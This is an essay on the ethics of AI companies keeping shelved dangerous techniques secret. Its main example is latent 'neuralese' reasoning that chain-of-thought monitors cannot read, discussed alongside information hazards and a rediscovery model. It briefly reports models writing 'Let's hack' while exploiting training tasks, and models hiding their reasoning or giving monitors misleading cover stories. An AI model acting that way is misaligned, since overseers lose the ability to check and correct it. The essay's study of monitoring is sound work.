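# Should AI Companies That Give Up a Capability for Safety Reasons Keep Their Progress Secret? The Ethics of Withholding Dangerous Technical Insight

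## What a company holds when it gives up a capability

A forgone capability is an ability or technique that a developer could pursue, or has partly built, but has decided not to pursue because of its risks. In a typical case, a research team at an AI company tries a new way of building or training a model, and the early experiments succeed. Someone then works out what a full-scale version would make possible or harder to control, and the company stops. The company still knows that the technique works, and it has much of the knowledge needed to make it work. It can keep that knowledge secret, share it with a few people, announce that it exists, or publish it. Physicists, biologists, cryptographers and computer-security researchers have faced similar choices. AI developers face this one in a commercial race, with a few rivals working on nearly the same problems.

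Withholding means deliberately not passing on an insight or result, as when a company declines to discuss an experiment. Denying that it ran the experiment would be deception rather than withholding, and would need a different justification.

Arguments about dangerous AI tend to treat three decisions as one: not releasing a finished model, not publishing a method, and not pursuing a line of research. A company can make any of them without the others. It can keep a finished model in-house while it builds the next one, as Anthropic did with its "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It can sell a model and keep its method secret, as most commercial developers do. Or it can drop a line of research and publish everything it learned, perhaps as a warning. Only dropping the research gives up a capability. A company that reserves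 a model for its own staff gives up sales but keeps the capability, and outsiders may have trouble telling whether a company is using a secret method or has set it aside.

### A model whose reasoning nobody can read

Suppose a company develops an architecture that lets a model reason without writing its reasoning down, then shelves it because nobody could check that reasoning. Knowing how current models reason helps explain what the company would be giving up and why it might want to.

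A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers once, which is called a forward pass. One pass allows enough steps of calculation for a quick answer but too few for a long proof. With chain of thought, the model gets around this limit by writing intermediate steps as text and reading them along with the question in later passes, so the text serves as working memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, this text is the only route by which information can get from later layers back to earlier ones. Sufficiently long reasoning therefore has to pass through the text.

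People can read a model's chain of thought, and so can a second AI system acting as a monitor. Models that exploit flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. Being able to read this text helps with safety, but only to a limited extent. Korbak and colleagues claim only that some of the reasoning appears there. The incriminating part may happen in the model's internal computation, and on easier tasks a model may not need to write out any reasoning.

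In latent reasoning, which researchers also call neuralese, a model feeds an internal vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, directly into its next step instead of first turning it into a word. The attraction is higher bandwidth. A token picked from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas a vector of 4,000 sixteen-bit numbers has room for 64,000. It is unclear how much of that room a model could use. *What is neuralese?*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, describes the gains as theoretical and so far undemonstrated.

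No developer has confirmed using full latent reasoning in a leading model, but Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, think competition may push companies towards it, because removing the language bottleneck could greatly improve efficiency and capability. Even without a full switch, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model. According to Fortune (2026), the model's design moves part of the reasoning out of language, though OpenAI says it limited the effect. There are also reasons to doubt that a full switch will come soon. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) treats it as an open question, because models learn to reason in language during their initial training and changing this would probably take much more optimisation.

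It is also not certain that latent reasoning would prevent monitoring. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared written and latent reasoning on mathematics and question answering, testing whether a monitor could detect when a model had relied on a hint. Latent reasoning was not always harder to monitor. When the researchers converted the latent steps into words and trained monitors on the result, those monitors did as well as monitors of written reasoning on mathematics but worse on question answering. Later research could therefore overturn the judgement about risk that led a company to shelve the architecture, which is one reason for the company to keep a record of why it stopped.

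Current guidance offers no obvious place for such a record. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to proceed with an architecture that people cannot monitor and, if they deploy the model, document the decision in its system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model). A company that decides against the architecture doesn't deploy the model, so it has no system card in which to record its decision.

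### Four layers of information

What the company knows about its shelved project divides into four layers, and it can make a separate decision about each:

- **The work happened.** The company ran experiments on latent reasoning.
- **It succeeded.** The model solved harder problems, or solved the same problems more cheaply, than one that reasons in text.
- **How.** This covers the architecture, the training procedure, the settings that mattered and the attempts that failed.
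- **Why the company stopped.** Its monitors could no longer tell what the model was planning.

Developers already disclose some parts of what they know and withhold others, even when they haven't given up a capability. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, produced with an unreleased research version of Claude. The public learned that the model existed and what it could do, but not how Anthropic had trained it. A researcher can also do the reverse, publishing a full design for latent reasoning without saying whether it works at scale. And a company can give its reason as a general policy ("we will not build models whose reasoning we cannot read") without revealing that it ever tried to build one.

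The separation is imperfect, because disclosing some layers reveals others. If a company announces that it abandoned a particular technique as too dangerous, listeners will infer that the technique worked, since there is little need to give up a failed technique for safety reasons. It is then hard for the company to disclose its reason without also revealing the result, unless it states the reason so generally that it could apply to work never attempted. Success also comes in degrees. Good results on a small model are evidence about a large one, and the company may stop precisely to avoid finding out whether the technique works at that scale. It would then be withholding an informed guess about the large model.

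### How true information does harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information, which can do harm directly or help someone else do harm. This risk is why these layers are worth separating. Bostrom lists many kinds of information hazard, and four of them apply to a shelved technique.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In the latent-reasoning project, this is the "how" layer, meaning the code, the settings and the list of fixes that turned a failing run into a working one. Companies guard this material closely even when they aren't giving up a capability. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic would generally try to share architectural details with outside evaluators where a risk assessment depends on them, but warns of "a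 high risk of inadvertent leaks".

An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He adds that showing something is possible can make others more likely to try to repeat it. A company with rivals can therefore create a hazard just by revealing that it succeeded. A rival laboratory with ample computing power and good engineers may lack only a reason to believe that a long and expensive effort will pay off.

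An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. Would-be attackers have more options than they can explore, so defenders who focus their public warnings on viruses help them choose. Korbak and colleagues cite openly published designs for latent reasoning from 2024 and 2025, so mentioning the general concept reveals nothing new, but it may still raise the concept's standing.

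This worry surfaced publicly after the reports about Astra's design in September 2026, when some replies from OpenAI suggested that critics who kept talking about neuralese risked bringing about the thing they feared. *What is neuralese?* counters that the people building frontier models know far more about the technique than the public does, while legislators, journalists and outside researchers need to hear about it before they can respond. This argument seems right about the general concept. It is much weaker for a specific, unpublished result, such as a demonstration that latent reasoning beats text by a wide margin, because rival engineers would not already know it.

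Signalling hazards come from what a statement or an action reveals about the person behind it. In Bostrom's example, able academics avoid subjects that attract cranks for fear of how working on them would reflect on their own abilities. A company that announces a discovery too dangerous to build also tells investors, recruits and rivals that it is ahead, and some of them will suspect that it made the announcement for that reason. Keeping quiet can also send a signal. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that there is something worth finding. Competitors may draw the same conclusion if a laboratory that has published steadily on a topic suddenly stops.

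Bostrom's military examples also show why a developer might choose not to pursue a technique rather than pursue it in secret. A country far ahead in weapons technology may be able to keep secret only about one generation beyond what its enemies have. Racing to the next generation then adds little to its lead and speeds up everyone's progress, so the country would do better to advance as slowly as its security allows. This reasoning applies to AI companies only to the extent that their secrets leak at a similar rate. Where they do, a finished system in secret use is a greater risk than notes on an abandoned experiment.

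Nearly any technical result carries some information hazard, so identifying one is not enough to justify silence. Bostrom catalogued the harms that knowledge can cause, but expressly did not assess how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

### The cases of 2026

Three episodes in 2026 brought these decisions into public view, though none is a clean instance of a developer abandoning a technique for good.

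OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, discussed Astra, a model then still in development. After several days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, meaning, roughly, that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and continued the rest. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on the models that the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time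 that a leading laboratory committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk.

By 1 September the company had firmer results, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Two days later the company released Astra with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The release came 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had delayed a release and slowed some research, but it did not permanently give up any capability. The episode is more useful as an example of disclosing some layers of information and withholding others. Citing the importance of transparency, the company told the public that the model existed, roughly how strong it was and why work had slowed, but it did not publish the recipe.

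The second episode concerns models that may never go on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. It reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Sources also described models that hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitors, so the problem that would lead a company to shelve latent reasoning may be arising in other ways. Most of the reported debate is about withholding finished models. One option under discussion is to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which would let the companies keep the capability in full. Some insiders go further and want the companies to stop training new models, which would mean not pursuing the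 research. The accounts are anonymous, and neither company has announced such a decision. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a fair objection to treating non-release as restraint in research.

Anthropic's change of policy in February concerned a promise about future conduct. From September 2023 the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The pledge always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The clause began as an exception for an "extreme emergency" and later let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones.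 Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause unilaterally. Of the three decisions, the pledge covered not releasing and not pursuing, but not whether to publish methods. Dropping it did not revive any particular shelved technique.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective-action problem as the reason for dropping the pledge to pause. If one developer pauses while others press on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's announcement (2026) adds that tests often cannot settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and an uncertain finding makes a weak case for asking everyone else to act. Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real and came to view the new policy fairly favourably. They still think that dropping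 the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger, which a written report is not.

Anthropic kept some conditional commitments, including one to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. A company with a technique that nobody else has made to work is in a similar position, on a smaller scale. The argument against pausing unilaterally assumes that rivals can go ahead regardless. That is plausible for training ever larger models, since every leading laboratory knows how to do it. Whether rivals go ahead with a shelved architecture depends partly on what they learn from the company that shelved it, and partly on how soon they would discover it themselves.

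## The moral case for staying silent, and the case against it

A company that shelves a dangerous technique may be able to slow its rivals simply by keeping quiet about it. Whether it ought to do so is a further question. Set out in full, the argument for withholding has five premises:

1. The insight would speed up a dangerous technology.
2. Others would not soon find it for themselves.
3. People would use the time gained well.
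4. The company can keep the secret.
5. No stronger duty requires the company to share what it knows.

If all five are true, the company should withhold the insight. The first four are mostly empirical and the last is moral. But the first four also involve some moral judgement, because calling a technology dangerous means weighing its harms against its benefits, and nobody can say whether people used time well without a view of what the time was for. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that people shouldn't speed up a serious danger if they can avoid it without giving up too much. Hardly anyone rejects that assumption, and people usually disagree about whether a particular insight meets the other conditions.

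The argument for silence needs all four empirical premises to be true, so it is weaker than any one of them. If a company gives each premise a 70% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. That could still justify silence if the danger is a catastrophe and the insight has few other uses, but it would be a poor reason to withhold an insight with large peaceful benefits.

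An insight can speed up a dangerous technology only if it works at full scale, and a company that stopped after small experiments can only guess whether it does. The argument for silence also requires that the technology do more harm by arriving early than by arriving late. For latent reasoning, that depends on how fast monitoring methods improve. Rediscovery alone can defeat the argument, because if a rival is going to find the same technique next month, silence delays the technology by a month at most.

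Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare for what comes after it, for example by building monitors that can interpret a model's internal vectors. Secrecy can hinder this preparation, because the fewer people who know about the technique, the fewer who know that they should be building such monitors. Telling more people helps with preparation but makes the secret harder to keep.

### Tartaglia burns his papers, then publishes

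The mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia considered both sides of this argument in the 1530s. French troops had wounded him in the face during the sack of Brescia in 1512, when he was a boy. According to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, he first turned to military questions in 1531. His *Nova scientia* opens with a letter to the Duke of Urbino, dated 20 December 1537, which Matteo Valleriani translates in *Metallurgy, Ballistics and Epistemic Instruments*.

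Tartaglia told the duke that he had learned to calculate a gun's range at any elevation from a single test shot. He had also found that a gun can hit the same spot at two different elevations, and he had studied incendiary mixtures. Then one day it struck him that perfecting an art so harmful to his neighbours, and especially to Christians in their constant wars, was cruel and deserved heavy punishment from God. He dropped the subject and tore up and burned his papers. He remembered some details against his will, but he refused to share them for friendship or reward, though many people asked.

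The threat of an Ottoman invasion changed Tartaglia's mind. With "the wolf" trying to get in among the flock, he no longer thought it permissible to hide his work, and he decided to share it with every Christian so that each could better attack the enemy and defend himself. Gunnery was as dangerous as before, but he now thought that a duty to help his own side outweighed his reason for silence. He also regretted having stopped the work, because he would have found more valuable things by then. As far as he reported, his years of silence had not left anyone better prepared.

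The problem with his new argument is that a printed book can reach anyone, including the Ottomans and the Christian princes whose wars had been his reason for silence. Tartaglia may have seen this. He planned to share part of the work in print and part by word of mouth, and he kept the fourth and fifth books out of print for "several reasons" that he did not specify. Those books were to contain the range tables and the details on incendiaries, the material a gunner could have used most directly.

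This story calls for caution because Tartaglia is the only witness to the burning, and he described it while seeking a powerful man's favour. Vermeir and Margócsy (2012), in *States of Secrecy*, note that artisans of the period often advertised their skills in print to attract patrons. Claiming to have refused money for secrets makes them sound valuable. His science was also less powerful than he believed. He built it on Aristotle's physics and treated a cannonball's path as a straight line, an arc of a circle and then a straight drop. The gunners of 1537 probably lost less from his silence, and gained less from his book, than he expected.

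### Helping, causing and allowing

Tartaglia's reasons for silence and for publishing both concerned the effects on other people. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a reason for silence that would hold even if silence changed nothing. A man whom Triclot identifies as a Boeing engineer had asked him for a copy of a paper relevant to guided missiles, which Wiener had written for a government committee during the war. Wiener (1947) published his refusal as an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels*.

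Wiener wrote that scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously sought it, but that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so is "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. Since he did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, he had to take responsibility for whom he told. He admitted this made him the censor of his own ideas, but he would not accept a censorship in which he had no part. He also conceded that the engineer could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so his refusal was only a protest "pro forma".

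By Wiener's own account, then, his silence would cause little or no delay. He could still object to being complicit, since a person can have grounds for refusing to contribute to a harm that will happen anyway. Critics at the time found this unsatisfying. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, an article in the socialist paper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility" and thought that less scrupulous critics had attacked it with better logic. Part of the answer is that Wiener wanted other scientists to hear about his refusal. He was glad that the paper was hard to find, because this gave him the chance to raise the moral issue, and he circulated the letter so that they could make their own decisions. A company that shelves a technique and tells nobody also avoids complicity, but it doesn't start that debate.

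Wiener took a different position on his wider field. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), a passage from *Cybernetics* also written in 1947, he warned that automatic machinery would devalue routine mental work as the steam shovel had devalued manual labour. But he thought that he and his colleagues could not suppress the new techniques, which "belong to the age", and that suppression would only hand them to the "most irresponsible and most venal" engineers. He recommended making sure the public understood what was coming and keeping one's own research to subjects far from war, such as physiology. He had already taken his warning to leading figures in the CIO, the American union federation, who listened with sympathy but could do little with it.

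The two positions are compatible. Giving a missile paper to a missile engineer directly helps with a particular weapon, while explaining cybernetics to the public contributes remotely to many things, some of them good. In his own field, Wiener advised forgoing some lines of research while still speaking openly about the dangers, and a company could do the same.

Moral philosophers also distinguish causing harm from allowing it, and many hold that causing it is worse. A company that publishes a method contributes to whatever its readers do with it. The readers' own choices reduce the company's blame but don't remove it, and the company is more to blame if the misuse was easy to foresee and the method made a real difference. A company that keeps quiet while people suffer for lack of the insight only allows harm. For anyone who accepts the distinction, this is a reason to choose silence when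 publishing and staying silent would lead to about equal harm. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would reject that reason.

Silence is harder to justify once the company suspects that others are approaching the same danger unaware. Failing to warn them would also be allowing harm rather than causing it, but most people recognise a strong duty to warn strangers of a hazard when doing so requires little sacrifice. The company can often warn them without revealing the method.

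There is good reason to think a company has no general duty to share an invention. It would have wronged nobody by never running the experiment, and withholding the result leaves other people roughly where they would have been. The company may still have specific duties, for example if it used public money or promised that everyone would benefit from its work. If the technique could also save lives, the people it could save have a claim on the company that competitors lack.

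### What scientists and the public can claim

The sociologist Robert Merton would have disputed a discoverer's right to withhold a discovery. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) inferred the unwritten rules of science from what scientists praise and condemn. He called one of these rules "communism", meaning common ownership. Under this rule, findings come from collaboration and belong to the community, and the discoverer can claim only recognition. Secrecy is therefore "the antithesis of this norm". His example was Henry Cavendish, an 18th-century scientist who kept important discoveries to himself. People admired Cavendish's genius but thought him selfish, and Merton concluded that scientists condemn suppressing a discovery even when there is no ulterior motive. He also thought this ethos conflicted with private property in technology. doc.surf's *Mertonian norms* notes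 that he illustrated the conflict with a court case, *U.S. v. American Bell Telephone*, in which an inventor claimed the right to withhold information from the public.

These objections to secrecy are less decisive when the technique is dangerous. Merton was reporting a norm, and scientists' condemnation of secrecy doesn't prove that they are right in every case. His rationale was that open communication extends reliable knowledge, but that doesn't help us decide whether to share knowledge that would do less harm if it came later. Cavendish's silence protected nobody, but when Merton wrote, physicists prompted by Leo Szilard were already withholding results on nuclear fission to protect people.

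Scientists don't consistently follow the norm of openness either. Vermeir and Margócsy cite a survey in which the share of scientists who felt safe discussing their current work with others fell from 50% in 1966 to 26% in 1998. An AI company that hides its profitable methods can hardly argue that scientific norms oblige it to publish a dangerous one. It also deserves little moral credit for staying silent if its commercial interests would have led it to do so anyway.

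Another of Merton's norms, organised scepticism, is harder for the company to set aside. It holds that scientists should examine one another's claims before accepting them, but a company that keeps everything secret is the only judge of whether its technique was dangerous. In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok accepted that scientists sometimes have practical reasons for secrecy, but she warned that new secret practices could become entrenched and distort the quality and direction of research.

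People outside science also have a claim to know, at least about dangers that affect them. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argues that citizens of a democracy have a basic right to know what their government is doing and why. He draws on Amartya Sen's finding that famines do not occur in societies with a free press, because government inaction becomes intolerable once newspapers expose the hunger. The right does not transfer directly to companies, but the reasoning about famine applies wherever people need to know of a danger to protect themselves. It supports telling the public that a kind of AI system may be impossible to monitor, and perhaps that someone has come close to building one, but not publishing the training procedure, which legislators would not need in order to act.

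Bok's book also offers a way to decide when a secret needs defending. In the passages quoted in Lee's *Bok*, a page of excerpts, she starts from the premise that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. She defines keeping a secret as intentionally blocking information from reaching someone, and argues that people need some control over what others learn to protect who they are, what they plan, what they do and what they own. A company can reasonably appeal to the need to protect its plans and property.

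Bok's presumption does little to justify the company's silence, because it covers only partial control over personal matters. As Lee also records, she rejects full control even there, because it would override the claims of people whom a secret might injure, betray or ignore. A technique that could make AI systems impossible to monitor isn't a personal matter, and it could injure a great many people. Bok gives no single test for judging secrets, as Kirkus Reviews observed, but she is inclined to mistrust them in public life. By her standards, the company owes someone an account of its secret.

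She also presumes equality, meaning that whatever secrecy is legitimate for one party should be legitimate for all unless special considerations apply. By this test, an AI company that would want to know if a rival had built a model with unreadable reasoning can't easily claim a right to conceal its own. The company can reply that it stopped and the rival did not. That difference is relevant, but outsiders have little reason to accept the claim unless they can check it.

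### Where silence turns into deception

Lying needs a justification from the outset, so a company that relies on the case for silence has to know when silence becomes deception. It can deceive without saying anything false. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* describes a doctor who cheerfully tells a patient that the test results will be available tomorrow. This is true, but the doctor has already seen early signs that the news is bad. The patient goes to sleep reassured, as the doctor intended.

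Suppose a journalist asks an AI company whether it is building a model that reasons in neuralese, and the company shelved that project the day before. The company can truthfully answer no, but if it does so to make the journalist think it never tried, it is being deceptive, as the doctor was. It would also be deceptive to publish only the failed experiments so that rivals conclude the approach is a dead end.

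A company that answers "We don't discuss unreleased research" is staying silent, because the answer leaves the question open. This works only if the company gives the same answer every time. If it normally denies false rumours and declines to comment on true ones, declining confirms the rumour, and the company will then be tempted to lie. The rule is much easier to adopt before the company has anything to hide.

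### The argument among AI researchers

In 2024 Tamsin Leake, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend), argued for near-total silence. Leake holds that nearly any idea about AI may be dangerous to spread. To be worth sharing, an idea has to help alignment more than it helps capabilities, meaning the general power of AI systems. Leake thinks almost nothing passes this test, because far more people work on capabilities, with far more money, and they would get most of the use out of anything published. Alignment also needs more work that researchers must do in sequence, so it suffers more when everything speeds up.

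Leake rejects several common excuses for publishing, arguing that ideas that are already public still carry what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, that warning people an idea is dangerous also tells them that it is powerful, and that even a small push in the wrong direction makes things worse. Leake concedes that alignment researchers would find their work harder without public exchange and that no infrastructure existed for sharing such work privately, but still advises keeping quiet.

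Leake also reports trying to steer capabilities researchers' attention away from concepts that would help them. This is withholding if the speaker simply talks about another topic they find interesting, but it becomes deception if they disparage an idea they believe would work.

Leake's case depends heavily on the first premise of the argument for withholding, that the insight would speed up a dangerous technology, and other researchers disputed that premise. They replied that ideas that greatly improve capabilities are hard to find and that most published papers make no real progress. People at the leading companies see a constant stream of proposals and ignore most of them, but they don't know which ideas are correct. Outsiders can't see the companies' secret progress, so they tend to overestimate how new their own insights are, and they may go on overrating an idea if they are too frightened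 to test it. The critics added that people who are afraid to talk about their ideas become afraid to think about them, which harms alignment research. Another objection was that if almost all AI research is suspect, it is hard to say why work on music generation, or Alan Turing's early papers, should have been exempt.

I find these replies persuasive against a lone researcher with an untested idea.

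The objections to secrecy are much weaker when a company has run the experiment, because it then has evidence that a particular idea works, which the critics say is scarce. One critic explicitly made this exception, saying that someone who finds a simple trick that improves training, and confirms it in small or medium-sized experiments, should think again before publishing.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had already made secrecy the default for its own research, took a more limited position in 2023 on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He supports this research and thinks more people should do it. But understanding how a model works can also show how to improve it, so he urged researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance capabilities. They would share these findings freely within a network of people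 from different organisations who had committed not to use them to advance the state of the art. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such findings, and thought it much more important to stop the open publication of direct capabilities research.

Soares acknowledged that secrecy would slow the research, but some respondents thought he had underestimated the harm. Interpretability produces tools as well as insights, and tools improve when thousands of people use them, report problems and fix them. One respondent would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. Another feared that if cautious researchers went quiet, the fastest progress would come from people who saw no danger. Both objections concern whether anyone would make good use of the time gained by secrecy. They are stronger for a monitoring tool than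 for a shelved architecture, because defenders need the tool itself but may need to know only that the architecture is possible.

### What two companies said they would publish

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. OpenAI presented this as a forecast and set no rule for what it would withhold or who would decide.

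Other parts of the Charter make it harder for OpenAI to treat an invention as simply its own. The company wrote that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Keeping that commitment could mean sharing insights it would otherwise withhold. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five new principles, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role* calls the company's most prominent statement of intent since the Charter.

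Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is more definite. It said that the company generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It defined this research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, including work that makes language models more efficient, which would cover latent reasoning. It also described how Anthropic held back the first version of Claude after training it in spring 2022. The company used the model for safety research and began deploying Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

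In the same document, Anthropic argued that it had to work with frontier models because some dangers might appear only in very capable systems and some safety methods work only on large ones. It acknowledged that safety research must not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

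Critics charge that Anthropic went on to advance the frontier anyway. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed its peers on most common tests and pushed the boundaries of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly left talks with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, believing that the company had committed not to advance the frontier. Some employees have replied that the company never made an explicit commitment, and that holding back was closer to a strategic priority at the time.

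The wording of *Core views* supports the employees. Anthropic said there that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which is well short of a promise to stay behind. A published document can't settle what the company may have told investors in private. The critics have a better case when they turn to Anthropic's stated reason. If the aim is to avoid speeding up progress, keeping the training methods secret achieves only part of it, because releasing a leading model is itself an idea hazard and gives competitors a commercial reason to match it.

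## Estimating how much delay silence buys

Silence delays the spread of a dangerous technique only until somebody else finds it or hears about it. Nobody can know how long that will take, but a company can make a rough estimate, and making one shows which facts matter most.

Suppose n other groups could find the insight, each at a rate of r per year. When r is small, it is roughly a group's chance of finding the insight in any one year. If the groups work independently and the rate stays constant, the expected wait until one of them succeeds is 1/(n × r) years. Leaks shorten the expected wait to 1/(n × r + m) years, where m is the yearly rate at which the secret gets out through departing staff, theft or careless talk.

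All the inputs here are invented. If 20 groups each have a 5% chance a year of making the discovery, silence delays it by about 12 months on average. A leak rate of 0.5 a year, or one leak every two years, cuts the average delay to 8 months. The actual delay could be much shorter or longer, as the table shows for this case and for one with only five capable groups.

| Groups, at 5% a year each | Leaks per year | Average delay | Even odds that the secret is out by | Chance that it lasts over a year |
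|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 12 months | 8 months | 37% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 8 months | 5.5 months | 22% |
| 5 | 0 | 48 months | 33 months | 78% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 16 months | 11 months | 47% |

Leaks also limit the delay. At 0.5 leaks a year, even an insight that nobody else could find would stay secret for only two years on average, so when a company's security is poor, the originality of its idea adds little delay.

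In practice the company won't know r, and this uncertainty changes the expected delay. Suppose it has 20 rivals and thinks r is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average rate is still 5%, but the expected wait rises from one year to about 2.8, because a rate of 1% implies a wait of five years. There is still about an even chance that somebody finds the insight within a year. A company that planned around a 2.8-year wait would be counting on a delay it probably won't get. It would do better to estimate the chance that the secret lasts long enough for people to build defences.

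### What the model leaves out

The model treats the groups as independent, but AI companies read the same papers, hire each other's staff and compete on the same benchmarks. If 20 groups take their direction from three leaders, n may be closer to three for an idea the leaders ignore. Once a leader shows interest, the others follow, and several may find the same thing within weeks. Imitation therefore makes rediscovery less steady than the formula implies, with long quiet periods and sudden clusters.

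Compute (the processing power that experiments need) can matter more than insight. Hundreds of researchers may already have had the idea, but if only a large training run can show whether it works, n is the number of groups that can afford the run and are willing to use their chips on it. As chips get cheaper, n goes up even if no one has a new idea. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists compute limits and the need for real-world data as possible bottlenecks in AI research generally.

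Some insights are also useless without others. A design for latent reasoning might fail in every laboratory that tries it until someone finds a stable way to train it. The rate at which rivals find a working combination would then jump from close to zero for all of them at once. A company with only one of two necessary pieces should ask how soon someone is likely to find the other, since publishing its own piece may do little harm now but a great deal later.

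### How often people make the same discovery

Researchers have tried to measure how often independent discovery happens. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed to thousands of cases in which scientists had independently made similar discoveries, which he called "multiples". He thought they suggested that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so those made only once need a special explanation.

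Cavendish, Merton's example of a selfish discoverer, fits this view, since other people rediscovered many of his unpublished findings, though it could take them decades. He had found what is now Ohm's law by 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

Merton cautioned that lists of multiples record the people who succeeded, but usually nobody knows how many others worked on the same problem and failed. A company estimating n and r therefore can't use these lists to work out how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to solve a problem within a given time. Merton also argued that a scientific genius is equivalent to a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would eventually make the same discoveries between them. If the insight came from one exceptional researcher, the company should assume a lower rate for its rivals.

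To find out how common multiples are, researchers need a record of finished but unpublished work, which structural biology has in the Protein Data Bank. Scientists deposit a protein's three-dimensional structure there at about the time they submit their paper, and the bank keeps the entry confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for teams that had deposited a structure before a competitor's structure of the same or a very similar protein became public, and so could not have copied it. Among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, they found 1,611 such races, involving about 5% of the projects. In one, teams in California and Leiden deposited nearly identical structures one week apart.

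Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, compared with about 3% in the records. Scientists in a competitive field can greatly overestimate how close their rivals are. A company that wants to publish or keep building has a motive to make the same mistake when it says that someone else will find the technique anyway.

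New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of this research, converts such figures into odds of rediscovery. If an abandoned idea has a 2–3% chance each year of being published by someone else, the chance that nobody will publish it within 20 years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12%. These annual rates correspond to n × r, the combined rate for all rivals, and imply average waits of 33 to 50 years at 2–3% and 10 years at 10%.

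The low rates are probably too low for finished work in a competitive field. Hill and Stein's 3% covers only the few months between deposit and publication. At that pace, the figure for a full year would be between 6% and 18%.

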